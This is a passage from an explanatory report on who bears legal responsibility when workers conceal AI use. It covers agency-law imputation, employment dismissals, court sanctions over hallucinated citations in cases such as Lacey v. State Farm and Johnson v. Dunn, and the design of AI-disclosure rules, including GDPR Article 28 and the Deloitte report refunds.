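The firm has made a false statement, because the partner spoke for it and the answer was wrong. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, explains that even an innocent misstatement by an agent can give the other side grounds to claim damages or undo the deal. If the contract itself promised that the firm would not use AI, the bakery only has to show that the firm broke the promise, regardless of anyone's state of mind. To recover more than a token sum, the bakery would still need to show a loss, which could be difficult if the report was accurate.

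Fraud is different because it requires knowledge that the statement was false. Here the bakery would need *imputed knowledge*. Section 5.03 of the Restatement treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. This applies even if the agent never passed the fact on. The rule stops principals from profiting from an agent's silence and then disowning the agent when a deal goes badly.

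DeMott gives the example of a dealer who sells a collector's painting as a Vermeer, knowing that it is a forgery. The collector believes it is genuine, but the law imputes the dealer's knowledge to the collector, and the buyer can sue both for fraud. The law would likewise impute the analyst's knowledge to the consulting firm, because it concerns the analyst's work on the report. If a receptionist noticed the chatbot on the analyst's screen, the law would probably not impute the receptionist's knowledge to the firm, since a receptionist has no duties concerning the report.

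The bakery's case is harder than DeMott's example, in which the dealer both knew the truth and told the lie. At the consulting firm, the analyst knew the truth, but the partner made the false statement without knowing it was false. If the analyst's knowledge and the partner's statement are both attributed to the firm, then the firm knowingly said something false, although nobody in it lied. A court might reasonably hesitate to call that fraud.

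The bakery's case would be stronger if the analyst had heard about the question and let the partner answer it wrongly. DeMott describes a similar rule for principals, who can be liable for fraud if they keep an agent ignorant while knowing the agent will mislead someone. The case would also be stronger if the partner had suspected the truth and avoided asking, which English judges call "blind-eye knowledge". Proving fraud can increase what the firm pays, because American courts may award punitive damages for fraud but not for breach of a warranty.

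Imputation has limits. A principal is not taken to know something its agent has forgotten, and an analyst who uses a chatbot every day may honestly not remember a year later which reports it helped with. Some American courts presume that an agent remembers what they learned recently, and DeMott prefers this approach because forgetting bad facts can be convenient. English courts have also considered where the agent learned the fact. In an 1884 case, a company was not taken to know what its secretary had heard at a family gathering. This limit shouldn't help the consulting firm, even if the analyst used a personal account at home, because the analyst was doing the firm's work.

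The firm might argue instead that the analyst was acting against its interests. Section 5.04 contains a narrow exception for such agents. The Ninth Circuit's *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, applies only to an agent acting "solely" for their own purposes or someone else's. An analyst who hides a chatbot's role to leave early or look clever has still written the report for the firm.

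DeMott makes the same point with an agent who is buying property for a client and hides a creditor's claim on it for fear of losing the commission. The agent has a selfish motive but is still doing what the client wanted, so the law imputes the agent's knowledge to the client. It does not do so if the seller bribed the agent to keep quiet.

The exception might therefore apply if a rival had paid the analyst to fill the report with a chatbot's inventions. Even then, the firm could be liable if the bakery had dealt with the analyst in good faith, or if the firm knowingly kept the benefit. DeMott noted in 2003 that English courts applied the exception more broadly. But if the firm brings a claim against the analyst, the analyst can't argue that the firm knew about the chatbot because the analyst did. The law doesn't impute an agent's knowledge to the principal when that would defeat the principal's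 claim against the agent.

### Discipline and dismissal

A breach of duty doesn't automatically justify dismissal. Courts and tribunals have started to decide cases about employees and AI, but the three that follow concern confidential data, private chats and behaviour towards colleagues, not employees passing off AI work as their own.

The closest case is from Beijing. 王 (2026) reports in *法治在线丨把数据表上传AI平台被辞退引发劳动争议 法院判了* that an insurance company dismissed a member of its legal staff, Ms Wu, for uploading a table of audit problems to an outside AI platform in July 2024. She wanted help with slides and data analysis, and her managers had recommended such tools. Under the company's own rules, dismissal required an intentional leak, which the company could not prove. It had not expressly banned outside AI tools or trained staff to use them, and it failed to prove that the table was confidential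 or that the upload had caused any loss. The court ordered the company to take her back and pay more than 46,000 yuan, and a higher court dismissed the company's appeal.

A Dutch employer also lost after it looked through the laptop of a consultant on sick leave, found ChatGPT conversations about negotiating severance pay, and dismissed him immediately. According to International Business Times UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026), the court held that the chats did not justify immediate dismissal and awarded him £6,517.42. Fujifilm won an Australian case described in Information Age's *Software developer loses case after using AI*. The Fair Work Commission upheld its dismissal of a senior developer who had become "ungovernable", partly because he relied on AI to communicate with colleagues. The dispute also involved a rude message to a colleague,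 so the decision is weak evidence that using AI is itself a ground for dismissal.

An employer who wants to dismiss someone for hiding AI use should have a clear rule and evidence that the worker knew about it. Silvapulle and colleagues give similar advice for Australia, where an employer's case is stronger if it has trained its staff and told them to use only approved systems. Its case is weaker if it has no AI policy, or if staff had unrestricted access to the AI system on a work device and reasonably thought they were allowed to use it. A worker who lies when a manager asks about AI will find it much harder to claim a misunderstanding than one who was never asked.

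### Why employers seldom recover the money

In principle, the firm can also make the analyst pay. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held a truck driver liable to his employer for damages caused by his careless driving, because employees owe their employers a contractual duty of care. Lord Denning had dissented in the lower court, arguing that no worker would promise never to make a slip.

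Employers seldom use this right. One reason, according to DeMott, is that suing a worker over an honest mistake may hurt other workers' morale. Another is that agents sometimes keep quiet because they reasonably think the principal wants them to, and a principal who sues may have to explain what it led them to believe. In her later article, DeMott adds that principals may rationally prefer to dismiss the person or settle.

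The firm would also struggle to recover the money from the analyst. If it paid the bakery £80,000 and the analyst could spare £400 a month, repayment would take almost seventeen years. Dismissing the analyst would end the salary meant to fund the repayments. Most of the loss therefore stays with the firm, and the worker mainly risks losing the job.

To succeed in a claim based on the analyst's silence, the firm would also have to show that it would have avoided the loss if it had known about the chatbot, for example because a colleague would have checked the figures. That is hard to show if the firm normally sends out reports without reading them. A freelancer's client may have a simpler remedy, which is to withhold some or all of the fee if it discovers the problem before paying.

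## How courts divide fault when lawyers pass on unchecked AI work

Employers seldom sue their own staff, so outsiders rarely learn how a firm divided the blame for bad AI work. Court filings are the main exception. Lawyers sign what they file, anyone with a legal database can look up the cases they cite, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check. If a citation is invented, a judge can make everyone who worked on the document explain their part under oath, and often publishes the findings.

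### What a signature certifies

A lawyer who signs a federal court filing promises under Rule 11 that existing law supports its legal arguments, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who reads every cited case but misunderstands one has probably kept that promise, while one who reads none of them has made no inquiry, whoever supplied the citations. The Supreme Court called this duty a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" in 1989, and Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama quoted that phrase in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025).

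The rule sets an objective standard, so a lawyer can break it without meaning to deceive anyone. A law firm also shares responsibility for a violation by a partner, associate or employee, unless the circumstances are exceptional. But the rule doesn't cover motions about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties demand evidence from each other. To punish false citations in those motions, a judge may have only the court's inherent power to sanction abuse, which requires bad faith or its equivalent. The two most detailed decisions about hidden AI use both arose from discovery disputes, so they contain findings about how bad each lawyer's conduct was.

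### What supervisors owe

Supervising lawyers have further duties under the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) writes and most states have adopted with changes. Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers clerks, paralegals and outside providers. ABA Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), reprinted in Browning and Brescia's *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, applies both rules to generative AI. A firm's managers must set clear policies on its use, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts, including training, to ensure that staff follow their professional duties. These duties differ from vicarious liability because a supervisor meets them by making reasonable efforts, even if an employee ignores the policy.

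The opinion lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not reread every contract in the full set. A tool designed for lawyers may also need less checking than a general chatbot, but lawyers can still trust it too much. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which leading AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

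Lawyers don't have to tell clients about every use of AI, but they must answer honestly if a client asks. They must raise the subject themselves if the AI's output will influence a significant decision, such as whether a case is worth pursuing, or if the client hired them for a particular skill or judgement and would not expect a machine to supply it. They also need the client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough.

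The opinion's only guidance on telling colleagues about AI use is a footnote suggesting that firms train staff to mark AI-generated material in their files, so that later readers know it may contain errors. Such a mark could have prevented the best-documented failure of this kind.

### *Lacey v. State Farm*

Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, jointly represented Jacquelyn Lacey in her lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. In April 2025 the parties were arguing over which internal documents State Farm could withhold as privileged. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge the court had appointed to handle the dispute, asked each side for a short brief.

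Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for another trial when he emailed an outline of the brief to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates on 9 April. He had researched it partly with CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, both made for lawyers, and with Google's Gemini, but he didn't tell them. The associate, who wrote the draft, had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. He checked the cases he had found himself on Westlaw but not the ones in Copeland's outline.

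The K&L Gates partner commented on the argument and presumed that someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland, who signed the brief, assumed this had already been done. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools until they had completed training, and neither of the two K&L Gates lawyers involved had access. But the block did not stop AI-generated text from arriving in an email from a trusted colleague at another firm.

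Wilner found some of the cited authorities persuasive and looked them up. One case did not exist, and a long quotation did not appear in the decision it supposedly came from. He emailed the lawyers that afternoon. About two hours later they filed a new version without those two items, and the associate thanked him and said they had been "inadvertently included". The new version still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Wilner learned about the AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves in sworn statements.

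According to ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms*, about nine of the 27 citations in the original brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know Copeland had used AI, "nor did they ask him". Copeland wrote in his sworn statement that the problem "began with me—full stop", because he had failed to tell his colleagues.

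Wilner found fault at three points. He called the undisclosed use of AI for the first draft "flat-out wrong", and thought Copeland had put the other lawyers at risk by sending them the results without a warning. He was also deeply troubled that those lawyers had not checked the research. But he thought the second filing was perhaps the worst of the three, because by then the lawyers knew something was seriously wrong with the citations and had removed only the two he had found.

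The K&L Gates lawyers swore they had not known about the AI, so they could hardly have disclosed it with the second filing. But they could have rechecked every citation, as both did a few days later when Wilner demanded an explanation. Copeland could have done that and also disclosed his use of AI. Wilner judged the three failures together as reckless and "tantamount to bad faith", so we can't tell from his decision what penalty each would have brought alone.

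He ordered the firms to pay $31,100, with $26,100 covering his own fees for dealing with the problem and $5,000 going towards State Farm's legal costs. Each firm was liable for the whole amount, so State Farm could collect it from either and leave them to settle their shares. K&L Gates had argued that its lawyers had not used AI or signed or filed the brief, but this did not reduce its liability. Wilner sanctioned no individual lawyer, because he thought their apologies were sincere and their admissions complete.

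Lacey lost the motion. Wilner struck out her briefs and refused her the further evidence she wanted, though he accepted that she was clearly not at fault. Her lawyers had argued that this would punish her for their mistake and that the invented cases described the law correctly. Wilner called the second argument "a pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense". The first is stronger, since a client can't check her lawyers' citations. But people who delegate work often bear the consequences of how others do it, and leaving the motion unaffected would have let her side gain from a brief containing fake law.

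### When the signer did not use the AI

Copeland both used the AI and signed the filing. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah appeal from the same spring, an unlicensed law clerk drafted a petition with ChatGPT, and a lawyer, Richard Bednar, signed and filed it. The Utah Court of Appeals' 2025 opinion records that neither Bednar nor his colleague Douglas Durbano knew the clerk had used ChatGPT, and that their firm had never discussed AI, even informally. The opposing lawyers could find one of the cited cases only by asking ChatGPT. According to Deseret News' *Utah attorneys sanctioned by appeals court for using AI* (2025), Bednar's lawyer said at the hearing that Bednar had trusted that somebody else had checked the citations.

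The court held Bednar responsible because he had signed the filing. He admitted breaking Utah's rule, which uses nearly the same words as Rule 11. The court ordered him to pay the other side's legal fees and give $1,000 to a legal charity. It also ordered that the client get back the fees for the petition, which left this client better off than Lacey in at least that respect. The judges were comparatively lenient because the lawyers had owned up, whereas the lawyers in an earlier New York case, *Mata v. Avianca*, took nearly three months to admit using AI. TechSpot's *Another lawyer punished for citing ChatGPT-created nonexistent cases* reports that the firm itself dismissed the clerk.

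In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner sued a former head of Alabama's prison system. William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow, drafted two motions for the defense and sent them to his supervisors for review. One supervisor, a partner named Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them or saying where they came from. Cranford proofread the additions, signed both motions and filed them. He told Judge Manasco that he didn't normally check citations his supervisors had added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, had let Cranford put Lunsford's name on both motions but had only skimmed one and had not read the other.

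The prisoner's lawyers found five false citations. Reeves admitted what he had done, accepted sole responsibility and asked Manasco not to punish his colleagues. But she punished all three equally, with a public reprimand, removal from the case and a referral to the state bar. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at Butler Snow. She reasoned that even a spot check would have exposed the problem, that Cranford had made no effort to check, and that Lunsford had neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to. Lunsford had asked to skip the hearing, which convinced her that he wasn't taking the matter seriously.

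Manasco released two other lawyers whose names appeared on the motions. One was an associate who had received copies of the drafts but had not worked on them, and Cranford had added the other's name by mistake. A lawyer named on a document was therefore not to blame unless they had helped prepare it or had authority over those who did.

Manasco also released Butler Snow. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission to use it for research, and Reeves admitted breaking that policy. After the errors came out, Butler Snow paid another law firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and that firm found no more fabrications. K&L Gates also had strict controls, yet Wilner made it pay. The outcomes differed partly because Manasco judged each firm and person on their own conduct, while Wilner was mainly deciding who should cover the costs of a joint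 failure. Butler Snow may also have benefited because the motions concerned discovery, so it did not have to overcome Rule 11's presumption that firms share responsibility.

Butler Snow's warnings protected the firm but made things worse for its lawyers, because Manasco thought that people who had heard so much about the danger had less excuse. This may help explain why she was harsher than the Utah judges about very similar behaviour. Bednar in Utah and Cranford at Butler Snow had each signed a colleague's invented citations without knowing that AI was involved. The Utah judges found that Bednar and Durbano had not knowingly or recklessly made false statements to the court, which the state's professional rules forbid, while Manasco called Cranford's failure to check "more than simple recklessness".

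Two other American decisions that Manasco discussed concern lawyers who had not drafted the filings themselves. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, two lawyers let a colleague sign motions for them, and he filed the motions without sending them copies first. The two lawyers paid $1,000 each, and the colleague, who had used the AI, paid $3,000. In *Versant Funding v. Teras*, a local lawyer in Florida filed a response that a lawyer from elsewhere had drafted with AI. The local lawyer had taken no part in the drafting but had to pay $500 for filing the response without checking the law. The lawyer who had used the AI paid $1,000.

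In June 2025, England's High Court decided *Ayinde v Haringey* together with a claim against Qatar National Bank. In the bank case, the claimant had used AI tools and other online sources to research the law for his own solicitor. Of the 45 authorities the solicitor relied on, 18 did not exist. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on a client for legal research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator. They also warned that in similar cases in future, courts would ask whether managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers had done enough to prevent the problem.

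| Case | Who used AI | Who was at fault without using it | What weighed most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | Partner at one firm | Partner and associate at another | Refiling with errors after a warning | Firms jointly paid $31,100 |
| *Garner* | Unlicensed clerk | Lawyer who signed | Signing without checking, then admitting it | Signer paid the other side's fees and $1,000, and the client got a refund |
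| *Johnson* | Supervising partner | Junior lawyer who signed, and head of the group | Nobody checked, despite many warnings | All three reprimanded and removed |
| *Wadsworth* | Lawyer who drafted | Two who let him sign for them | A signature carries a personal duty | $3,000 for the user, $1,000 each for the others |
| *Versant* | Lawyer from outside Florida | Local lawyer who filed | Filing without checking | $1,000 for the user, $500 for the local lawyer |

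In these cases, not knowing about the AI did not excuse anyone who had a duty to check the work. The duty is to confirm that the cited cases exist, which a lawyer can do without knowing how a colleague found them. A confession by the AI user did not relieve the others either, because the judges assessed each person's failure separately. In *Wadsworth* and *Versant* the user paid more than the colleagues who had not known, but in the other three American decisions the court did not penalise the user more heavily. Courts therefore seem to care less about whether someone hid AI use from a colleague than about whether false citations reached the court. This makes sense for judges, whose main concern is the accuracy of filings, but a law firm deciding whom to trust afterwards may reasonably consider the concealment worse.

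Honesty after discovery usually helps, but lawyers can't predict how much. The lawyers in *Mata* first defended their fake cases as real and paid $5,000, while those in *Johnson* admitted the problem within days and were disqualified from the case. Manasco concluded that small fines did not work, because if they did "there would not be so many cases to cite".

Some judges have since followed her and others have not. In March 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama cited *Johnson* on the need for a serious sanction in *State National v. Dimon Treadwell* (2026). Four days earlier, the court in *Moulder v. Davis School* (2026) required two lawyers only to take two courses each on AI ethics and professional responsibility. They had already repaid the other side's costs of $1,525.50.

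### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated content. A typical entry is a November 2025 immigration ruling by Britain's Upper Tribunal that involved one invented case and four misrepresented ones. The database listed 2,184 decisions by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American, according to the company Vaquill AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 at the end of 2025, so the total tripled in less than ten months.

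That growth doesn't prove Manasco wrong about harsher penalties, because more people use AI each year and judges have learned to look for invented cases. Many of the offenders also represent themselves, so courts can't remove them as counsel or refer them to a bar. In a February decision, the Fifth Circuit (2026) counted 239 cases in the database that involved American lawyers, roughly a quarter of the 979 entries listed on 1 March.

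Very few of these cases can involve one colleague hiding AI use from another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. A lawyer with no colleagues can hide AI use only from the client and the court. Some of the 114 cases involved more than one firm, such as when local lawyers filed a brief that another firm had written, but nobody seems to have counted how often one firm didn't know the other had used AI.

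The database is also a record of failures. If Copeland had stayed silent but his citations had all been correct, probably nobody outside his firm would have known that he used AI. So the cases are good evidence of how judges treat hidden use that produces false citations, but they can't be used to estimate how often hidden use produces them.

### Work without signatures or citations

Most office work never goes before a judge, but the lawyers' cases apply fairly well to the partner at the consulting firm whose analyst put a chatbot's invented visitor count into a report for a bakery chain. No rule makes the partner certify the report, but the firm has promised the bakery reasonable care, and a partner who sends the report out without asking about any of the figures has done much what Bednar did. The cases carry over because the duty to check comes from presenting the work to someone who will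 rely on it. They apply less clearly to a colleague who only contributes a paragraph to an internal memo and never promised anyone that the rest was right.

The bigger difference is how much work checking takes. At five minutes each, looking up all 27 citations in *Lacey* would have taken just over two hours, and a search for any invented case would have found nothing. The partner can't look up a visitor count in the same way. If the report gives no source, verifying the figure could mean sending someone to stand outside the shop for a week. A court would be much less likely to call the partner careless for not doing that.

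The partner could, however, ask the analyst where the number came from, which takes a minute. The K&L Gates lawyers could have found the errors without Copeland's help, so Wilner mentioned only in passing that they had not asked him. When a partner can't test the content, the only practical safeguard is an honest answer, so more of the fault should fall on a worker who hides the AI use. For this kind of work, the equal punishments in *Johnson* would be hard to justify if the partner had asked and the analyst had lied.

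The cases offer almost no guidance when the unchecked AI work is a judgement. Manasco distinguished invented citations from typing errors and from legal or factual claims that are "the subject of reasonable debate". A chatbot's shortlist of job applicants is nearly always open to such debate. A manager who accepts the list unread may still be careless, but proving it would take evidence of how the manager made the decision.

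Errors outside court can also last longer. Haber argues in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that AI's mistakes spread through professional work as people reuse each other's documents, until nobody can tell them from established knowledge. Haber's examples include a research article that the journal PLOS ONE retracted over 18 unverifiable references, and a study of public software projects in which about a third of the AI-written code had serious security flaws. Editors can look up a article's references, but flawed code may run for months while appearing to work.

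Haber also argues, too strongly, that professional liability rules presume intentional misconduct and therefore miss such errors. Bednar intended no deception and still had to pay, and ordinary negligence claims don't require intent. Outside the courts, the greater obstacle is finding out who did what. Wilner could reconstruct the history of a ten-page brief within days because he could demand sworn statements and see the outline itself. A bakery that doubts a report can't demand this evidence unless it sues.

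The duty to respond properly to a warning carries over most easily because it doesn't depend on a signature or a citation. In May 2025 a White House health commission published a report with fabricated sources that AI had probably generated. Haber recounts that officials at first dismissed them as "formatting issues" and later issued a revised version. If the bakery complains that one visitor count looks wrong and the firm corrects only that number, the firm repeats what Lacey's lawyers did in their second filing. It should instead ask the analyst how the figure came about and recheck the counts for every other site.

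## Rules that require AI use to be disclosed

A disclosure rule requires an analyst to report AI use even if the partner doesn't think to ask where a figure came from. Clients, governments, courts and academic journals have all written such rules since ChatGPT appeared, and the rules' requirements differ widely.

### What a rule has to settle

Every disclosure rule needs a trigger, the event that creates the duty to report. A rule that applies to "any use of AI" covers even a spelling checker, while one that applies only to "text written by AI" doesn't cover an analyst who gets a visitor count from a chatbot but writes the sentence reporting it themselves.

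The rule must also specify who tells whom. Suppose a freelancer works for an agency, which works for a consulting firm, which works for a bakery chain. The bakery learns that the freelancer used a chatbot only if the freelancer tells the agency, the agency tells the firm, and the firm tells the bakery. If each of the three discloses 80% of the AI use it knows about, the bakery hears about roughly half of it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

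A disclosure can be as brief as the words "AI-assisted" or as detailed as a list of the figures that a chatbot supplied. Its timing matters just as much, because a partner who learns about the chatbot a month after the report goes out can only warn the client, when the figures could have been checked beforehand.

Finally, a disclosure rule has to include a consequence for not reporting AI use. Let *d* be what a worker loses by reporting it, *q* the chance that the employer discovers unreported use, and *F* the punishment for hiding it. A worker who considers only these losses will report when *d* is less than *qF*. If a worker who reports loses credit worth three hours' pay, and the employer discovers one hidden use in twenty, the punishment has to exceed sixty hours' pay. An employer that is unlikely to discover hidden use therefore needs either a very harsh punishment or a way to reduce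 what workers lose by reporting.

### Five designs

A ban is the easiest rule to write, but it discourages workers from disclosing AI use, because anyone who has broken the ban must admit misconduct to do so. Judge Neals's intern was subject to two bans and didn't tell anyone about using AI.

A worker who must report any use of AI does not have to judge which uses to disclose, but the principal can receive too many notices to read. If ten employees each produce four AI-assisted documents a day, their manager receives 200 notices a week and will soon stop reading them.

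A duty to report only material use, meaning use that could change what the principal does, produces fewer and better notices. But the worker decides what is material, and may have a reason to call the use trivial or may not know that chatbots invent sources. Examples help workers avoid honest mistakes. An employer could define material use to include any fact, quotation or source that came from an AI system, any professional judgement it supplied, and any confidential information the worker gave it.

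A certificate of verification requires the worker to confirm that they checked the content, but not to say whether they used AI. This avoids the disclosure penalty, and the check catches invented citations whether a person or a chatbot made them up. But a worker can easily sign the certificate without checking. It also does little when AI made a judgement, such as a shortlist of job applicants, because there is no source to compare the judgement with. Nor does it reveal whether a worker pasted a client's secrets into a chatbot.

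The strictest rules require the worker to get the principal's consent before using AI, and they include a *flow-down clause*, a contract term that each party must also impose on the next party down the chain. The principal can then refuse, or allow one use and forbid another. Asking takes time, though, and a worker with a deadline may not wait for an answer.

The analyst who needs visitor counts for the bakery's report shows how the designs differ, even when the analyst obeys every rule.

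| Rule | What the analyst does | What the partner knows before the report goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Finds the counts without a chatbot | That AI should have had no part in the report |
| Report any use | Marks this report "AI-assisted", like most others | That AI did something somewhere |
| Report material use | Reports that a chatbot supplied the counts | Which figures to check |
| Certificate | Traces every count to a source, then signs | That the counts have sources, but not whether AI helped |
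| Prior consent | Asks before opening the chatbot | Which tool the analyst wants to use, and for what |

### A working model from data protection

European law has applied the consent design to personal data since 2018. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data for the controller. Article 28 sets the rules for a processor that wants to bring in another company, commonly called a sub-processor.

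Suppose the bakery gives the consulting firm its loyalty-card records and instructions for analysing them. The bakery is the controller and the firm is its processor. If the firm wants to run the records through an AI company's service, that company will normally be a sub-processor, and Article 28(2) requires the firm to get the bakery's written authorisation first. The bakery can authorise that particular company or give a general authorisation. Under a general authorisation, the firm must tell the bakery about any sub-processor it intends to add or replace, so that the bakery can object.

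Under Article 28(4), the firm's contract with the AI company must impose the same data protection obligations that the firm owes the bakery. If the AI company fails to meet them, the firm remains fully liable to the bakery, so the firm has its own reason to choose a good supplier.

This fits AI use well because notice comes before the work, silence doesn't count as permission, and the party the principal chose remains liable. A client could copy it by requiring written approval for each AI tool and task, making the supplier bind its subcontractors to the same term, and holding the supplier responsible for all the work delivered.

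However, the model has gaps. The GDPR covers only personal data, so the firm could ask a chatbot about footfall at each site without the bakery's consent. Article 28 also contains no procedure for resolving an objection, and a small client may find that its only choice is to accept a new sub-processor or change suppliers. The biggest difficulty is that an individual employee, such as an analyst, is part of the firm and not a sub-processor, so the firm has to pass the duty on through its staff rules. If the analyst pastes the loyalty records into a personal chatbot account, the firm has probably broken Article 28 without knowing it, since it has neither the bakery's authorisation nor a suitable contract with the AI company.

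### Two Deloitte reports

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which the government penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. At first, both sides did what a prior-consent rule requires. Deloitte proposed using AI and set out the tools, risks and safeguards. The department assessed the proposal and agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool, running on the department's own systems, for analysing computer code.

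Deloitte later told the Department of Finance, which manages the panel of consultants that Australian agencies hire from, that its team had also used AI for two "publishing related tasks" before delivering the work. The team used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

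The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books and an article that do not exist. It also cited a real article about welfare law, under a false title, to support a point about software design. An academic, not the client, discovered these errors. A journalist sent questions to the employment department on 22 August, and the department asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day.

Deloitte and its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, then disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. On 2 September Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance that it had told its client the "nature and cause of the errors". The client replied six days later that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to generative AI. It asked Deloitte to correct the record and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. It also noted that Deloitte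 had admitted its team had not followed the firm's policy on telling clients about AI.

On 26 September Deloitte supplied a corrected report. It said that its findings had not changed and that the methodology now recorded "the agreed use" of AI on the code. Its covering letter did not mention the AI that had completed the citations. *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the Greens, a party critical of the firm, reports that officials told a Senate hearing in October that Deloitte had refunded the instalment. The instalment was about 22% of the A$440,000 contract.

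A similar case in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador involved a more expensive report. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a 526-page plan for the province's health workforce, which cost just under $1.6 million and which the government released in May 2025. In November, the Independent, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited made-up papers, some attributed to real researchers who had never worked together. Deloitte Canada responded that it had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations and that it stood by its recommendations. By 25 November, nobody had announced a refund.

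In Australia, the consent procedure worked for the code analysis, but nobody applied it to the citations. The team may have considered completing citations to be clerical work, too minor to raise with a client. A rule limited to "substantive" use might well have led to the same mistake, because completing a citation sounds like formatting. An AI system that only corrects a citation's punctuation is harmless, but one that fills in a missing title can invent it and so create false evidence. A safer rule would require disclosure whenever the AI could add or change a fact, whatever the worker calls the task.

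A department that has approved one use of AI can also be misled, because it may reasonably assume that it has heard about every use.

### What governments ask of suppliers

Australia now has some of the clearest procurement terms on disclosing AI use, and they apply to the panel through which the employment department hired Deloitte. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026), published in July, requires an agency to state in its request for quotes whether suppliers may use AI. If the agency allows AI, each supplier must provide information "about its proposed use of AI systems in the delivery of the services". The guide also warns agencies that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive.

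Once the work begins, a supplier with permission to use AI may use only systems the agency has approved, must check the quality of their output and must keep detailed records of their use, according to an email that the Department of Finance released. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* describes plans for another clause that would keep consultants fully responsible for their services whether or not they use generative AI.

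Under these terms, Deloitte's use of MyAssist for citations would have been a breach even if every citation had been right, because the department had not approved that system. But the department had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for code. If the team had used that tool to complete the citations, Deloitte could have argued that it had used only an approved system. An agency can prevent this argument by approving each tool for a named task.

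Australian agencies also have model AI clauses from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets the government's technology policy. Mallesons' *The DTA's Model AI Clauses* explains that agencies can use them when buying AI or when a seller may use AI to deliver a service. The government's lawyers considered the EU's AI Act and model clauses when drafting the Australian clauses, according to AGS's *Legal update no327*. The DTA has since revised its software and cloud contracts. techpartner.news' *DMP2's Software and Cloud module updated to combat ambiguity, unclear guidance* reports that buyers and sellers had asked for stronger AI obligations and practical guidance on enforcing them.

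Britain relies more on questions at the bidding stage. Procurement Policy Note 017, which the Cabinet Office published in February 2025 for central government buyers, does not stop suppliers from using AI to write their bids. It includes sample questions about whether a bidder used AI in its tender, whether the bidder checked the output, and whether AI will form part of the service. Buyers can choose whether to ask these questions, and the answers about bid writing don't affect the score, which should make it easier for bidders to be honest. But a supplier's answers at the tender stage won't tell the buyer if an employee uses a chatbot eight months into the contract, so the contract also needs to include a continuing duty to disclose AI use.

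In the United States, a memorandum from the White House budget office (M-25-22, April 2025) advises federal agencies to consider whether to make contractors disclose AI use that the agency didn't ask for. The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for agencies across the government, has also introduced a standard AI clause, according to PubKGroup's *Counsel Commentary*.

Some American states go further than that advice. A state health department's clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Artificial Intelligence Clause in Contracts* forbids recipients of the department's funds from putting state data into generative AI without prior written permission. Recipients must tell the department immediately if they learn this has happened, disclose any generative AI in their goods or services before providing them, and cover any losses from their use of generative AI. The duty to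 report a breach is especially useful because an organisation often discovers an employee's AI use only afterwards.

### Declarations to courts

Lawyers and judges disagree about whether a lawyer should have to declare AI use. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report from the body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, compares rules in several countries. In the Northern District of Texas, anyone who files a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page, and the judge may ask which parts the AI helped to write. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania requires anyone who uses generative AI for a filing in his cases to identify the exact portions it generated, name the tool, explain how they used it and certify that they have verified every citation.

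In New South Wales, an affidavit or witness statement must state that AI did not generate its content. Lawyers there may use AI for written submissions, but must confirm that every authority they cite exists, is accurate and is relevant. Singapore does not require people to declare AI use in advance, but a court may ask someone who used AI to declare that they followed the court's guidance.

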